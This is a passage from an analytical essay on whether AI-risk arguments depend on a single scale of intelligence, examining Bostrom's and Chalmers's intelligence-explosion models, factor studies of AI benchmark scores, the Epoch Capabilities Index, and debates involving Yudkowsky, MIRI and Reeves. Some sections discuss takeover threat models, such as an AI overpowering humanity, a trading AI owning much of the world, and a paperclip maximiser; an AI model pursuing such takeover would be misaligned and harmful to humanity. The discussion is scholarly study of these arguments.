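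I think he is right about what Bostrom wrote but wrong to claim that there is "no reason" to expect runaway growth without a single quantity. Such growth could happen if certain abilities improved each other strongly enough, though nobody in the exchange shows that they do.

Yudkowsky asks the same question by analogy with a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky wants to know the corresponding number for an AI, which is how much new thinking it gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself. He expects an "intelligence fizzle" if that number is below 1 and an explosion if it is well above 1.

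A number like k describes how strong the feedback is and doesn't rank minds. It can still combine several dimensions, and Yudkowsky says his scenarios are points on a spectrum that compresses several of them. In the model above, the product ab determines whether growth takes off, so someone who knew only that a was large could get the answer wrong.

### Chalmers without intelligence

Chalmers had already published a version of the argument that drops general intelligence, in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaces it with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, so systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. H is a capacity we care about that rises when G rises far enough. He suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H.

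The proof starts from the assumption that we can create a system with δ times our own level of G, where δ is more than 1. Because G amplifies itself, that system can create another with at least δ times its own level, and the nth system has at least δ<sup>n</sup> times ours. If δ = 1.1, each system need only have 10% more G than the one before for the forty-ninth to have more than a hundred times our level. H then explodes along with G, provided nothing prevents these systems from using their capacities.

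Chalmers calls the crucial assumption a proportionality thesis, and he explains how it could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might allow a further gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time. Every system in this series is better than its creator, but none gets more than about 21% above the starting point. The series is compatible with Good's reasoning that a better designer can design a better machine. Ranking systems from less to more intelligent is therefore enough to show that progress continues, but not that it amounts to an explosion.

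Chalmers's version therefore still needs measured distances, since "10% better" has to mean something. But these are distances in programming ability, where we could at least compare how long two systems take to write the same program. His assumptions also only have to hold for some type of system we could build, whereas a single scale of intelligence would have to cover octopuses as well.

The link between G and H then becomes a separate assumption. A machine might keep getting better at programming without improving much at science, war or making peace. Chalmers thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, because a brilliant programmer that lacked some ability could perhaps build another system that had it. His example is that skill at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but might help it create happy ones. He still calls the strength of such links an open question, and we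 need test results to tell how far abilities correlate in people and in today's AI systems. He thinks that if anything stops an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be that people or machines don't want one.

The date of Chalmers's version matters for the motte-and-bailey charge. He published it four years before Bostrom's book and Davis's review, and Yudkowsky cited the paper in 2013. When MIRI quoted it against Davis in 2015, saying that it was if anything more plausible than Bostrom's version, MIRI was using an existing argument, not inventing a new position in response to criticism. Readers could still fairly ask why Bostrom put the one-variable equation in the main text and the many-dimensional alternative in a note.

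### Passing Einstein

The claim that AI will soon overtake Einstein once it has reached the village idiot can't be defended in the same way. It predicts how long AI will take to get from one level to the other, so it needs both the distance between them and AI's rate of progress, measured on the same scale. Knowing that Einstein ranks above the village idiot gives us neither. Alexander's two invented scales had the same order, but one implied fifty years' warning and the other implied one year.

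A further problem with several abilities is that the prediction depends on what we mean by overtaking, even if everybody agrees on the measurements. Suppose the village idiot scores 40 on each of four abilities and Einstein scores 60 on each. A machine starts at 30 on all four, then gains ten points a year on the first three and two points a year on the fourth. If we average the abilities with equal weights, the machine gains eight points a year and takes two and a half years to pass from the village idiot to Einstein. If overtaking means matching each man on every ability, the machine reaches the village idiot after five years and Einstein after fifteen, so the crossing takes ten years.

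A defender could give up the general prediction and make a separate one for each ability. Chess ratings and the time taken to finish a task have units, so it makes sense to ask how quickly a machine crossed the human range in chess. Quick crossings in many fields would be good evidence that the next one will be quick too. But for the overtaking to be sudden, all the crossings would have to happen together, and the speed of each one would not show that they will.

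Bostrom also has reasons for expecting a fast takeoff that don't involve Einstein. One is that an AI which had just learned to read as well as a person could then read the whole internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a system wouldn't have read most of the internet already, while it was still learning to read. Developers have since trained language models in roughly this way. The objection concerns one source of speed, and neither it nor Bostrom's argument depends on the spacing of a scale.

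### From ability to power

A machine that surpassed each person at everything might still lose to eight billion people, so dominance over individuals is not enough to show that it could overpower humanity. Bostrom allows for this. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the guide to his chapter on superpowers, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

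It is too strong in another respect, because a machine that was hopeless at many things might still be dangerous. A LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, illustrates this with a model in which every system has three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and a level of power equal to their product. The post assumes that the three systems below would be equally hard to build. The first column of results uses the post's formula, and the other two instead add the abilities or count only the weakest.

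| Social, spatial, scientific | Product | Sum | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 | 45 | 5 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 | 110 | 5 |

By the post's formula, the social specialist is the most powerful. It would also be more powerful than a person who scored 12 on everything (a power of 1,728), although it is worse than that person at two of the three abilities. The post suggests that joining a social specialist to a spatial one might produce a muddled system with scores of 21, 21 and 5, whose power of 2,205 would be less than either had alone. The post concludes that the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow field.

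So this step can do without a single scale of intelligence, but the model uses a single scale of power instead, and the choice of formula matters as much as the choice of weights did before. The post multiplies the abilities because a creature with almost none of one ability would probably lose to an all-rounder. The all-rounder also wins if a system is only as strong as its weakest ability. Systems may not even form a single ranking by power, since one might beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first, but the argument only has to compare the machine with a humanity that is trying to stop it.

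Commenters on both posts disagreed about how that comparison would turn out. One said that a general system can search for the easiest way to take over, while a narrow one depends on a single method working. Another worried about an AI that only traded shares and ended up owning much of the world. Someone replied that people would close the stock markets before that happened and require buyers to sign for shares on paper, in person. Closing the markets would be less effective against an AI that could do something else instead, so being able to do many things may matter more than being extremely good at one.

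MIRI bases part of its case on speed, which has units. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* considered a smaller, thousandfold speed-up and asked whether an average person fails to take over the world only because they don't live to 75,000. Someone else replied that a long life is the wrong comparison, because a boxer with twice your stamina beats you after a long fight, but you might never land a punch on one who moves twice as fast. They disagree about what speed is good for, and a scale of intelligence wouldn't settle that.

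Bostrom also thinks a "wise singleton", which is patient, internally coordinated and has no opponents, could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with only the abilities of present-day humans. He thinks some systems that were strong in only a few narrow areas would have enough ability too. This argument doesn't apply to an AI that still has to deal with humanity, because that AI has opponents.

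The argument's remaining premise, orthogonality, concerns goals and needs no ranking of intelligence, although people state it in terms of "levels" of intelligence. Yudkowsky argues for it by construction. If a system can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips, and its answers are connected to whatever controls its actions, it will pursue paperclips. Fodor doubts that a machine able to reflect on the meaning of life would keep such a goal. One of his commenters imagined a paperclip maximiser that answers moral questions by simulating clever people and reporting what they say, without caring about the answer. Fodor replied that the simulated people would be separate agents, whose goals the machine would then have to manage. This disagreement could arise over a single machine, without comparing its intelligence to that of anything else.

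The table gives the weakest ranking that will support each step, and what the step still has to assume.

| Step | Weakest ranking needed | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities (Good) | Dominance | That such a machine is possible |
| A machine surpasses people in virtually all domains (Bostrom) | Near-dominance | A choice of domains |
| A machine surpasses "the most intelligent human" (Chalmers's AI+) | Full order, at least among people | That somebody is at the top |
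| The machine designs a better machine | An order in skill at AI design | That better designers make better designers |
| Bostrom's growth equation, as written | Measured distances on a single scale | How effort and recalcitrance change |
| Several abilities grow explosively | Measured distances within each ability, but no single scale | That the abilities feed each other strongly enough |
| AI passes quickly from the village idiot to Einstein | Measured distances on a single scale | The speed of AI progress on that scale |
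| The machine overpowers humanity | No ranking of minds, but one comparison of power | Which abilities bring power, and how people respond |
| Almost any abilities can go with almost any goal | None | That reflection wouldn't change the goal |

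## How well a single scale fits test results from people and AI systems

The motte-and-bailey charge assumes that the single scale is hard to defend. We can partly check this with test results, which show how much of the difference between people, or between AI systems, one number captures. It captures a lot in both cases, but that gives little support to a single scale for all minds.

### The general factor in people

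In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. He proposed that a single general intelligence, g, explained the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the research since then. One component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. The g-factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. g also predicts education, job performance and health.

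The first component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, its share of the variation is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If each pair of ten tests correlates at 0.4, the first principal component accounts for 46% of the variation in scores. This percentage is another measure of how strongly the tests correlate and doesn't explain why they do.

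A general ability is one explanation for why test scores correlate, but the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that they would also correlate if the tests drew on overlapping sets of smaller processes. If people had a hundred unrelated abilities and each test used a random fifty of them, two tests would share about twenty-five, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would then account for 55% of the variation. That is as strong as the factor in real test results, even though the example includes no general ability.

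Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. The pattern is well established, but researchers dispute its cause. Gould's objection to reducing intelligence to one number is stronger against the claim of a single cause than against the pattern, though a component that accounts for half the variation in test results is still an incomplete summary of them.

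### Why g doesn't rank species

Krakauer mentions evidence of a g-factor in mice as well. But each factor comes from comparisons within one species, so we can't infer from them how far a person is above a mouse, or even that the two factors measure the same thing.

Body size has the same problem. Big dogs tend to be longer, taller and heavier than small dogs, so one number summarises a dog's measurements quite well. One number would also work for pythons. But a three-metre python is longer than a Labrador and not nearly as tall, and neither the number for dogs nor the number for pythons shows which animal is bigger.

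In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the puzzles in IQ tests at best correlate with a broader cognitive capacity "in one species". Language models can already score above the human average, but nobody should conclude from this that they have human-level general intelligence. Bostrom gave the same warning about a hypothetical AI with an IQ of 6,455.

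### Factor studies of AI systems

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating each system as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of test problems) as a test. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* with the data behind its own index of AI capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both use scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Krakauer collected scores from developers' reports and outside evaluations. All four analyses find a dominant first factor.

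| Study | Systems analysed | Benchmarks | First factor's share | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | From 2023 or later | About half | Borderline: good at agentic tasks, worse at vision and maths |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 7%: reasoning against routine execution |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None retained |
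| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | None retained |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the studies use different benchmarks and statistical methods. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores. Zhu started with 548 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, and kept the 421 that had scores on enough benchmarks. Only 96 had scores on all twelve.

To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the data with a same-sized table of random numbers. A component's eigenvalue shows how many benchmarks' worth of variation it captures. The first component captured 9.53 out of 12, and random data would rarely give more than 1.79. The second captured 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data could produce, so this rule keeps only one factor. Other rules keep more. Zhu cites a study that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* argues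 that such conflicts arise partly because the benchmarks don't cover enough kinds of ability, and that AI may need different tests than people do.

Part of the general factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. If we tested children aged from five to fifteen and ignored their ages, reading would correlate with arithmetic, and both would correlate with shoe size. AI models also get better at most things from year to year. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu extracted three factors, more than the rule keeps, adjusting for date reduced the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so uncertain that the share might not have fallen at all. A similar adjustment in Krakauer's data reduced the first component from 90% to 77%. A strong general factor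 remained in both cases, and the adjustment may also have removed some real improvement in general ability.

Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline.

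Krakauer also reports that after he removed the general component, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, which he takes as evidence of specialisation beneath it. Most of this effect is arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so what remains of each model's scores adds up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on another. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that remained positive are better evidence of specialisation. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53).

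### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which AI benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

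The second component in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. The author first described it as a measure of being good at agentic tasks, where a model acts through several steps, but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude", and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic. GPT-5 was at the other extreme. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't claim that it settles the question.

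If the contingent account is right, a single scale fits AI systems partly because of the market, and a developer with different priorities could build a system that didn't fit on it.

*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) raises a related doubt about what the factor measures. It defines intelligence, in people or machines, as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals. An IQ score means less if the person has practised the questions, and AI developers train their models on enormous amounts of material that may resemble the benchmarks. Gignac and Szodorai therefore think current scores are better evidence of "artificial achievement" than of artificial intelligence. They don't reject the search for a general factor, and would look for artificial general intelligence in the variation shared across performances on different tests.

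### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a serious attempt to put AI models on one scale. Epoch AI built it from 41 benchmarks. Old models have rarely been tested on the newest benchmarks, and new models often haven't been tested on the old ones, so comparing average scores would be unfair. Epoch AI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several of them, and gives more credit for doing well on the harder ones.

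In outline, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and a model with capability C has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores one half. A steep benchmark separates models sharply near that point but gives little information about models far above or below it.

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The wide range of the models' release dates also raises both figures. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. The index uses an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

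Epoch AI also says that the scale is linear, so a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability* is a harder thing to measure in equal steps than that suggests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions dictate the intervals, as they do for IQ. The formula shows why. If we define S = e<sup>C</sup> and T = e<sup>D</sup>, the expected score becomes

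S<sup>a</sup> / (S<sup>a</sup> + T<sup>a</sup>)

Both versions predict the same scores and put the models in the same order, so we can't use the benchmark results to choose between them. But equal steps on one scale are unequal on the other. When C rises from 1 to 2 to 3, S rises from 2.7 to 7.4 to 20.1.

Distances on a scale can mean more when they are tied to something measured in units. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This gives a five-point gain a practical meaning for the models and tasks that METR tested, but not to the distance between a village idiot and Einstein.

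Even the order of models is uncertain when their scores are close. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3.

### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to any such index. To build one, they say, we would have to divide cognition into types of task, decide how much each type matters, and combine a system's results into one score. We might also choose a formula that gives a low score to a system that is hopeless at something important. One scoring method might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but they argue that there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different score. As with the students' marks, we can't tell from the results which weights are right.

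Using a wider range of tasks doesn't solve the problem. People can't detect electric fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in place. Counting those tasks lowers human scores, while leaving them out favours the tasks that matter to us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to list all possible goals and environments, let alone weight them.

For the AI models that exist today, though, the choice of weights often makes little difference. The average correlation between Zhu's twelve benchmarks is 0.79. Suppose every pair correlated at exactly that level, and two researchers each built an index by averaging six of the benchmarks, with none in common. Their indices would correlate at 0.96. The two indices could still rank a particular pair of systems differently, but across the whole population they would usually rank the same systems as strong and the same ones as weak.

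An index can also predict results that it doesn't include. Zhu predicted the scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks in the set. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the scores being predicted. Three factors did slightly better, at 81%, but that advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

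A number can be useful for predicting test results even if it doesn't measure a single underlying thing. In the example with a hundred unrelated abilities, results on nine tests would help to predict the tenth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore a strong objection to the claim that an index measures how much intelligence a system has, but a weak objection to using the index to guess how a new language model will do on another benchmark.

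### Uneven profiles

The disagreements are easiest to see among the best models. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index after OpenAI released it in September 2026, but it scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. OpenAI's own table, which noze's *GPT-6 Astra* discusses, lists scores with tools of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

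The order of the two models also varied between overall scores. Astra was ahead on Epoch AI's index. On one version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, the table gave Astra 61.2 and Fable 5.1 65.7. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the two were level on a newly revised version. This is the situation Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, although differences in how the models were run may also have contributed to the mixed results.

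By November both companies had replaced these models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the ECI, and which of the two scored higher still depended on the test. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* reports that Astra led by 78.3% to 72.8% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, while Fable led by 45.6% to 44.2% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode. Both leads are uncertain, because the FrontierCode gap is small and the Agents' Last Exam result covered 122 tasks for Astra but only 113 for Fable, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

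Robotics is a clearer example of uneven progress. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, more than double Fable 5.1's 27.6%. The same upgrade raised the score on a demanding coding benchmark only from 56.3% to 69.9%. Someone who knew only that the new model was better overall could not have predicted which ability would improve so much.

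A person and an AI system differ more from each other than two language models do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this sort of profile "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few people would make. They don't think that an obvious mistake or a brilliant result on one kind of test proves whether a system has general intelligence.

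Another approach is to report a profile of separate abilities, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) does for AI systems. Krakauer explains that the paper's standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and that its framework comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. That theory has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Separate scores reveal weaknesses that an average would hide. But the list of abilities comes from research on people, so it is better suited to judging whether a machine can do what people do than to comparing all minds.

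### Two versions of the single scale

A single scale is defensible as a rough summary of present AI systems. Systems that do well on some benchmarks generally do well on others, and one overall score predicts much of a system's performance across them. Kelly's denial that there is any ladder of intelligence is too strong if it covers this kind of summary. The scale works best for comparing language models whose overall scores are far apart. Decisions that depend on one ability or a narrow lead also require separate scores for individual abilities.

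This evidence doesn't justify a ranking of all possible minds. The factor studies compare AI models with each other, and g comes from comparisons among people. Neither puts a mouse, a person and a future machine on a common scale, and a strong correlation among existing systems might not hold for one built differently. Weights chosen for human purposes could still produce such a ranking, but other weights could reverse the order of any two minds that were each better than the other at something. The bailey, as the charge defines it, is therefore hard to defend, but a writer who says only that today's AI models fall roughly into order isn't claiming it.

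## Whether writers retreated when challenged

A single scale for all minds is hard to defend, so a writer who relied on one had a reason to retreat when somebody objected. We can check whether anyone did only where both the objection and the answer survive. Few such exchanges exist, and the one that best fits the charge comes from a newsletter rather than any of the well-known books.

### A leap along the spectrum

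Reeves (2025), in the weekly newsletter *AGI Friday*, compared intelligence to a spectrum on which everyone from the village idiot to the supergenius fits into a narrow band. He placed AI below the village idiot overall, but thought it might "leapfrog to ultra-mecha-Einstein level before we know what happened". He called this the E-M spectrum argument, presumably because visible light is a narrow band of the electromagnetic spectrum.

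The objection to Reeves was that intelligence isn't linear, so nobody can rank every animal, person and machine by IQ. AI was already far better than people at chess and arithmetic but far worse at being a useful employee. Reeves answered the following week in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*. He mentions there that xAI's Grok 4 has just come out, which dates the answer to July 2025.

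He says that treating intelligence as one-dimensional was "just a simplification" for the sake of the analogy. He instead defines AGI as AI in which people can no longer identify any way that it is dumber, less capable or less agentic than they are. This is roughly dominance. He says the date might be hard to pin down, but that a growing baby does become smarter than a chimp, even though the day it happens is also hard to pin down.

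Reeves then asks whether an adult human is smarter than a chimp in literally every way, and answers "Ok, no". So he gives up dominance too. He fears the ability to reshape the world, as people do when they irrigate deserts or eradicate diseases. Chimps may be better than us at a few things, but they survive because we let them. He is now comparing power, and he needs neither a scale of intelligence nor a machine that is better than us at everything.

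His case meets the first four tests of the motte-and-bailey charge. He used the single scale, then fell back on a different claim that is easier to defend. He made both claims himself, and he made the second because somebody had attacked the first. The fifth test is whether he went on drawing conclusions that depend on the scale.

Reeves's argument for a sudden leap in AI capability depends on how narrow the human range of intelligence is, so it needed the single scale. The motte-and-bailey charge would be fair if he had dropped the scale and kept the leap. Instead, he reports that he argued the matter out with Kenny Easwaran, who began as his opponent, and that he now believes a sudden tipping point "mostly doesn't matter". He still fears AGI that is more capable than humanity and has goals that conflict with ours, however smoothly it arrives.

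Reeves says near the top of the same post that he still takes the possibility of a leap seriously, but he no longer rests the danger on suddenness. Near the end, he wonders whether a smoother rise would give people more chances to pull the plug or just make the danger harder to notice. He dropped the conclusion along with its premise, and did so in public, so this counts as a concession, although his subtitle undersells it by dismissing the objection as "ultimately a quibble". The verdict would have to change if a later issue of the newsletter brought the leap back as a main reason for alarm.

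Easwaran still disagrees with him on one point: he thinks that however skilled AI systems become, they will do some things that look incredibly dumb to us and are bad for the systems. They may learn to avoid their weak spots, as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system attempting something really big will run into some of them. He doesn't think this removes the risk of extinction, but he expects the danger to look weirder than most depictions of it. If Easwaran is right, no machine will ever satisfy Reeves's definition of AGI, but Reeves could still be right to worry.

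Easwaran also observed that Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, two prominent writers on AI risk, avoid the term AGI and instead discuss the specific capabilities that worry them. This is close to Alexander's remedy of dropping the contested word.

### What Yudkowsky's readers said in 2008

In the comments on *My Childhood Role Model*, one reader almost immediately raised the same objection to Yudkowsky's diagrams, refusing to accept "the idea of intelligence as a scalar value". Another reader defended the strong claim without retreating from it. This reader asked for a better way to specify how effectively a system steers its environment into particular future states, and asked which important aspect of intelligence a scalar couldn't express.

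A third reader accepted the order of the minds but not the distances. This reader argued that Einstein might be 20% smarter than them, three times as smart or ten times as smart, and that each answer would be correct on some scale. Somebody then proposed the "sentience quotient", a logarithmic scale that puts people at about 13 and possible superintelligences as high as 50. It measures how efficiently a thing processes information, and another reader pointed out that a Josephson junction, a superconducting electronic component, scores around 23 without being very smart.

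Anna Salamon, who later co-wrote the 2012 paper with Muehlhauser, distinguished between a scale of how much design effort it takes to build a mind and a scale of what the mind can accomplish. She wrote that on the first scale, the distance from chimp to human is obviously far greater than the distance between two humans, but that this is less obvious on the second. Yudkowsky replied that this was a "fair point" and agreed, though he doubted that the two scales would differ as much as the commenters thought.

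He added that anyone can push Einstein far to the right by choosing a biased scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He asked whether a natural scale from any non-human perspective, such as a chimpanzee's, would favour Einstein so heavily. He therefore partly conceded the point about the spacing between minds but still placed them on a single line.

He explained that he was trying to discuss the "generator" that produces accomplishments. If we locked one of two cloned Einsteins in an asylum and let the other do physics, their accomplishments would differ even though their minds were the same. He also imagined a virus that killed enough people with high IQs to lower the whole curve by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists, but they might be people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's.

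This is a good argument that societies choose physicists partly by rank, but a weaker one about how far apart the minds are, because the new physicists might not be able to do the old physics. If the lowered curve kept its shape, people who scored above 145 on the old norms would be about forty times rarer.

One comment does sound like a retreat to the motte, though it comes from a reader defending Yudkowsky, not from Yudkowsky himself. The reader writes that the essay's point is "not about any specific metric, but about the badness of our intuitions". But the reader has just made a claim about metrics, that the gap between chimp and village idiot is larger than the gap between village idiot and Einstein "on most reasonable metrics".

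Another defender came closer to making the switch that the charge describes. He called intelligence "obviously not a scalar" but said that it has a scalar component, at least in humans, and cited g. In the same comment he advised Yudkowsky to add more examples of how stupid Einstein is compared with a Jupiter Brain. Since g comes from tests on people, it can't support that comparison. Still, he might have meant only that a Jupiter Brain would beat Einstein at everything, which doesn't require a single scale.

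A persistent critic in the thread complained that everyone was ignoring the very simple point that no single property of minds goes up or down. Yudkowsky doesn't address this point in his reply to Salamon. A later edition of the essay changes "the Singularity" to "the intelligence explosion" in the opening sentence and keeps the diagrams. Yudkowsky hadn't left the bailey, so this edition wasn't a return to it.

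### An easier position, declined

Yudkowsky gave up part of the diagram in 2025. A user on X wrote that the diagram, which shows a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, had turned out to be "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but added that it was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

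In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested a reading more favourable to Yudkowsky, in which the chart had perhaps only ever illustrated how much room there is above Einstein, so that recent progress in AI had no bearing on it. A critic who had welcomed Yudkowsky's admission found this convincing and started to apologise for misreading him. Yudkowsky replied that no retraction was needed and that he really had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

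A writer in the habit of retreating would have accepted the reader's offer. But the episode is only indirect evidence on the charge, because the dispute was again about spacing. Yudkowsky kept using the village idiot and Einstein as levels in the same year that he and Soares denied on their web page that intelligence is a simple scalar. He may have written "apparently" to show that the levels are rough.

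He had also changed what the distance measures, from difference in brain design in 2008 to years of AI research in 2025. Years are a real unit, but they measure how fast the field moved with particular methods. Several people in the discussion made this point in his defence, arguing that language models learn from human writing and so may have reached something like a human level quickly, then slowed down for reasons that reveal little about how far apart two human minds are.

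### MIRI's answer to Davis

When MIRI defended Bostrom against Davis, it went further than Bostrom's own caveats. It saw no obvious reason to expect a number even as informative as g for artificial general intelligence, and it warned that any overall score for Deep Blue or Google Maps would obscure important skills and deficits.

Later in the same reply, however, MIRI says that some of Bostrom's routes to superintelligence look "orders of magnitude larger than the cognitive advantages Einstein has over a village idiot". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so comparing the two gaps this way requires units for both. This looks more like a return to the bailey than anything else in the exchanges considered here.

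MIRI's main example is speed, and the crossing-out method works well on it. A machine might think a million times faster than a person, while Einstein certainly didn't think a million times faster than the village idiot. This is enough to support MIRI's conclusion that Davis can't infer much from the gap between an elephant and a mouse. But nobody has a unit for counting orders of magnitude in the other advantages on Bostrom's list, such as editable software or new mental modules. MIRI's wording therefore goes beyond what its own caveats allow, though its argument from speed holds.

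### Defenders who never used the scale

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) replied to Kelly's essay in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017). The reply argues that superintelligence could exist even if all of Kelly's objections were true, because it "only needs to outperform us". It seems an open question to CITP whether machine intelligence is inherently multidimensional, but CITP bluntly rejects Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" would be meaningless if it were.

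The example is baseball, where a center fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, and hit accurately and hard. These are different skills, but every major league center fielder is far better than the author at each of them, and therefore far better at the position.

CITP accepts that if intelligence remains multidimensional, machines will surpass us gradually, in one dimension after another, with no single moment when they do. A writer who accepts this can't also predict that AI will shoot past Einstein on a certain date. CITP still calls it almost certain that machine intelligence will surpass ours eventually, quite possibly within our lifetimes. It never asserted a single scale, so it had no such claim to retreat from.

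A reader of the reply reasonably asked whether we know the component skills of intelligence as well as we know those of a center fielder. The baseball example works because the list of skills is short and agreed, and because one player is far better at all of them. It can't rank two professionals when one runs faster and the other hits harder, and the comparison between people and today's AI systems is closer to that case. The same reader suspected that if machine intelligence differs in nature from ours, people who proclaim its superiority are changing the rules of the game. CITP could answer that it compares results on tasks, however a mind achieves them.

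*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point through parody. It was published on April Fools' Day and doesn't mention Kelly, so it is better read as a reply to the objection than to him. The paper offers seven proofs that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, since it could refer to height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and that with infinitely many such metrics, any future machine will surely be larger than us on some and smaller on others. The paper concedes in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

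The parody refutes the inference that things can't be compared without an agreed metric. A container ship is taller and heavier than any person and takes up more space, so we can call it larger without first choosing a metric. Reeves, who calls the parody "devastating and hilarious", quotes this part against his own critics.

But the parody only helps with calling one thing larger than another, not with later steps that depend on how much larger it is. Suppose a machine shaped like a person starts at 1.2 metres and 25 kilograms and grows ten centimetres a year without changing shape. Its weight rises with the cube of its height, so when it reaches 1.8 metres it is 50% taller but weighs about 84 kilograms, more than three times as much as at the start. Its growth was steady if measured by height but accelerated if measured by weight, from about 7 kilograms in the first year to about 13 in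 the last.

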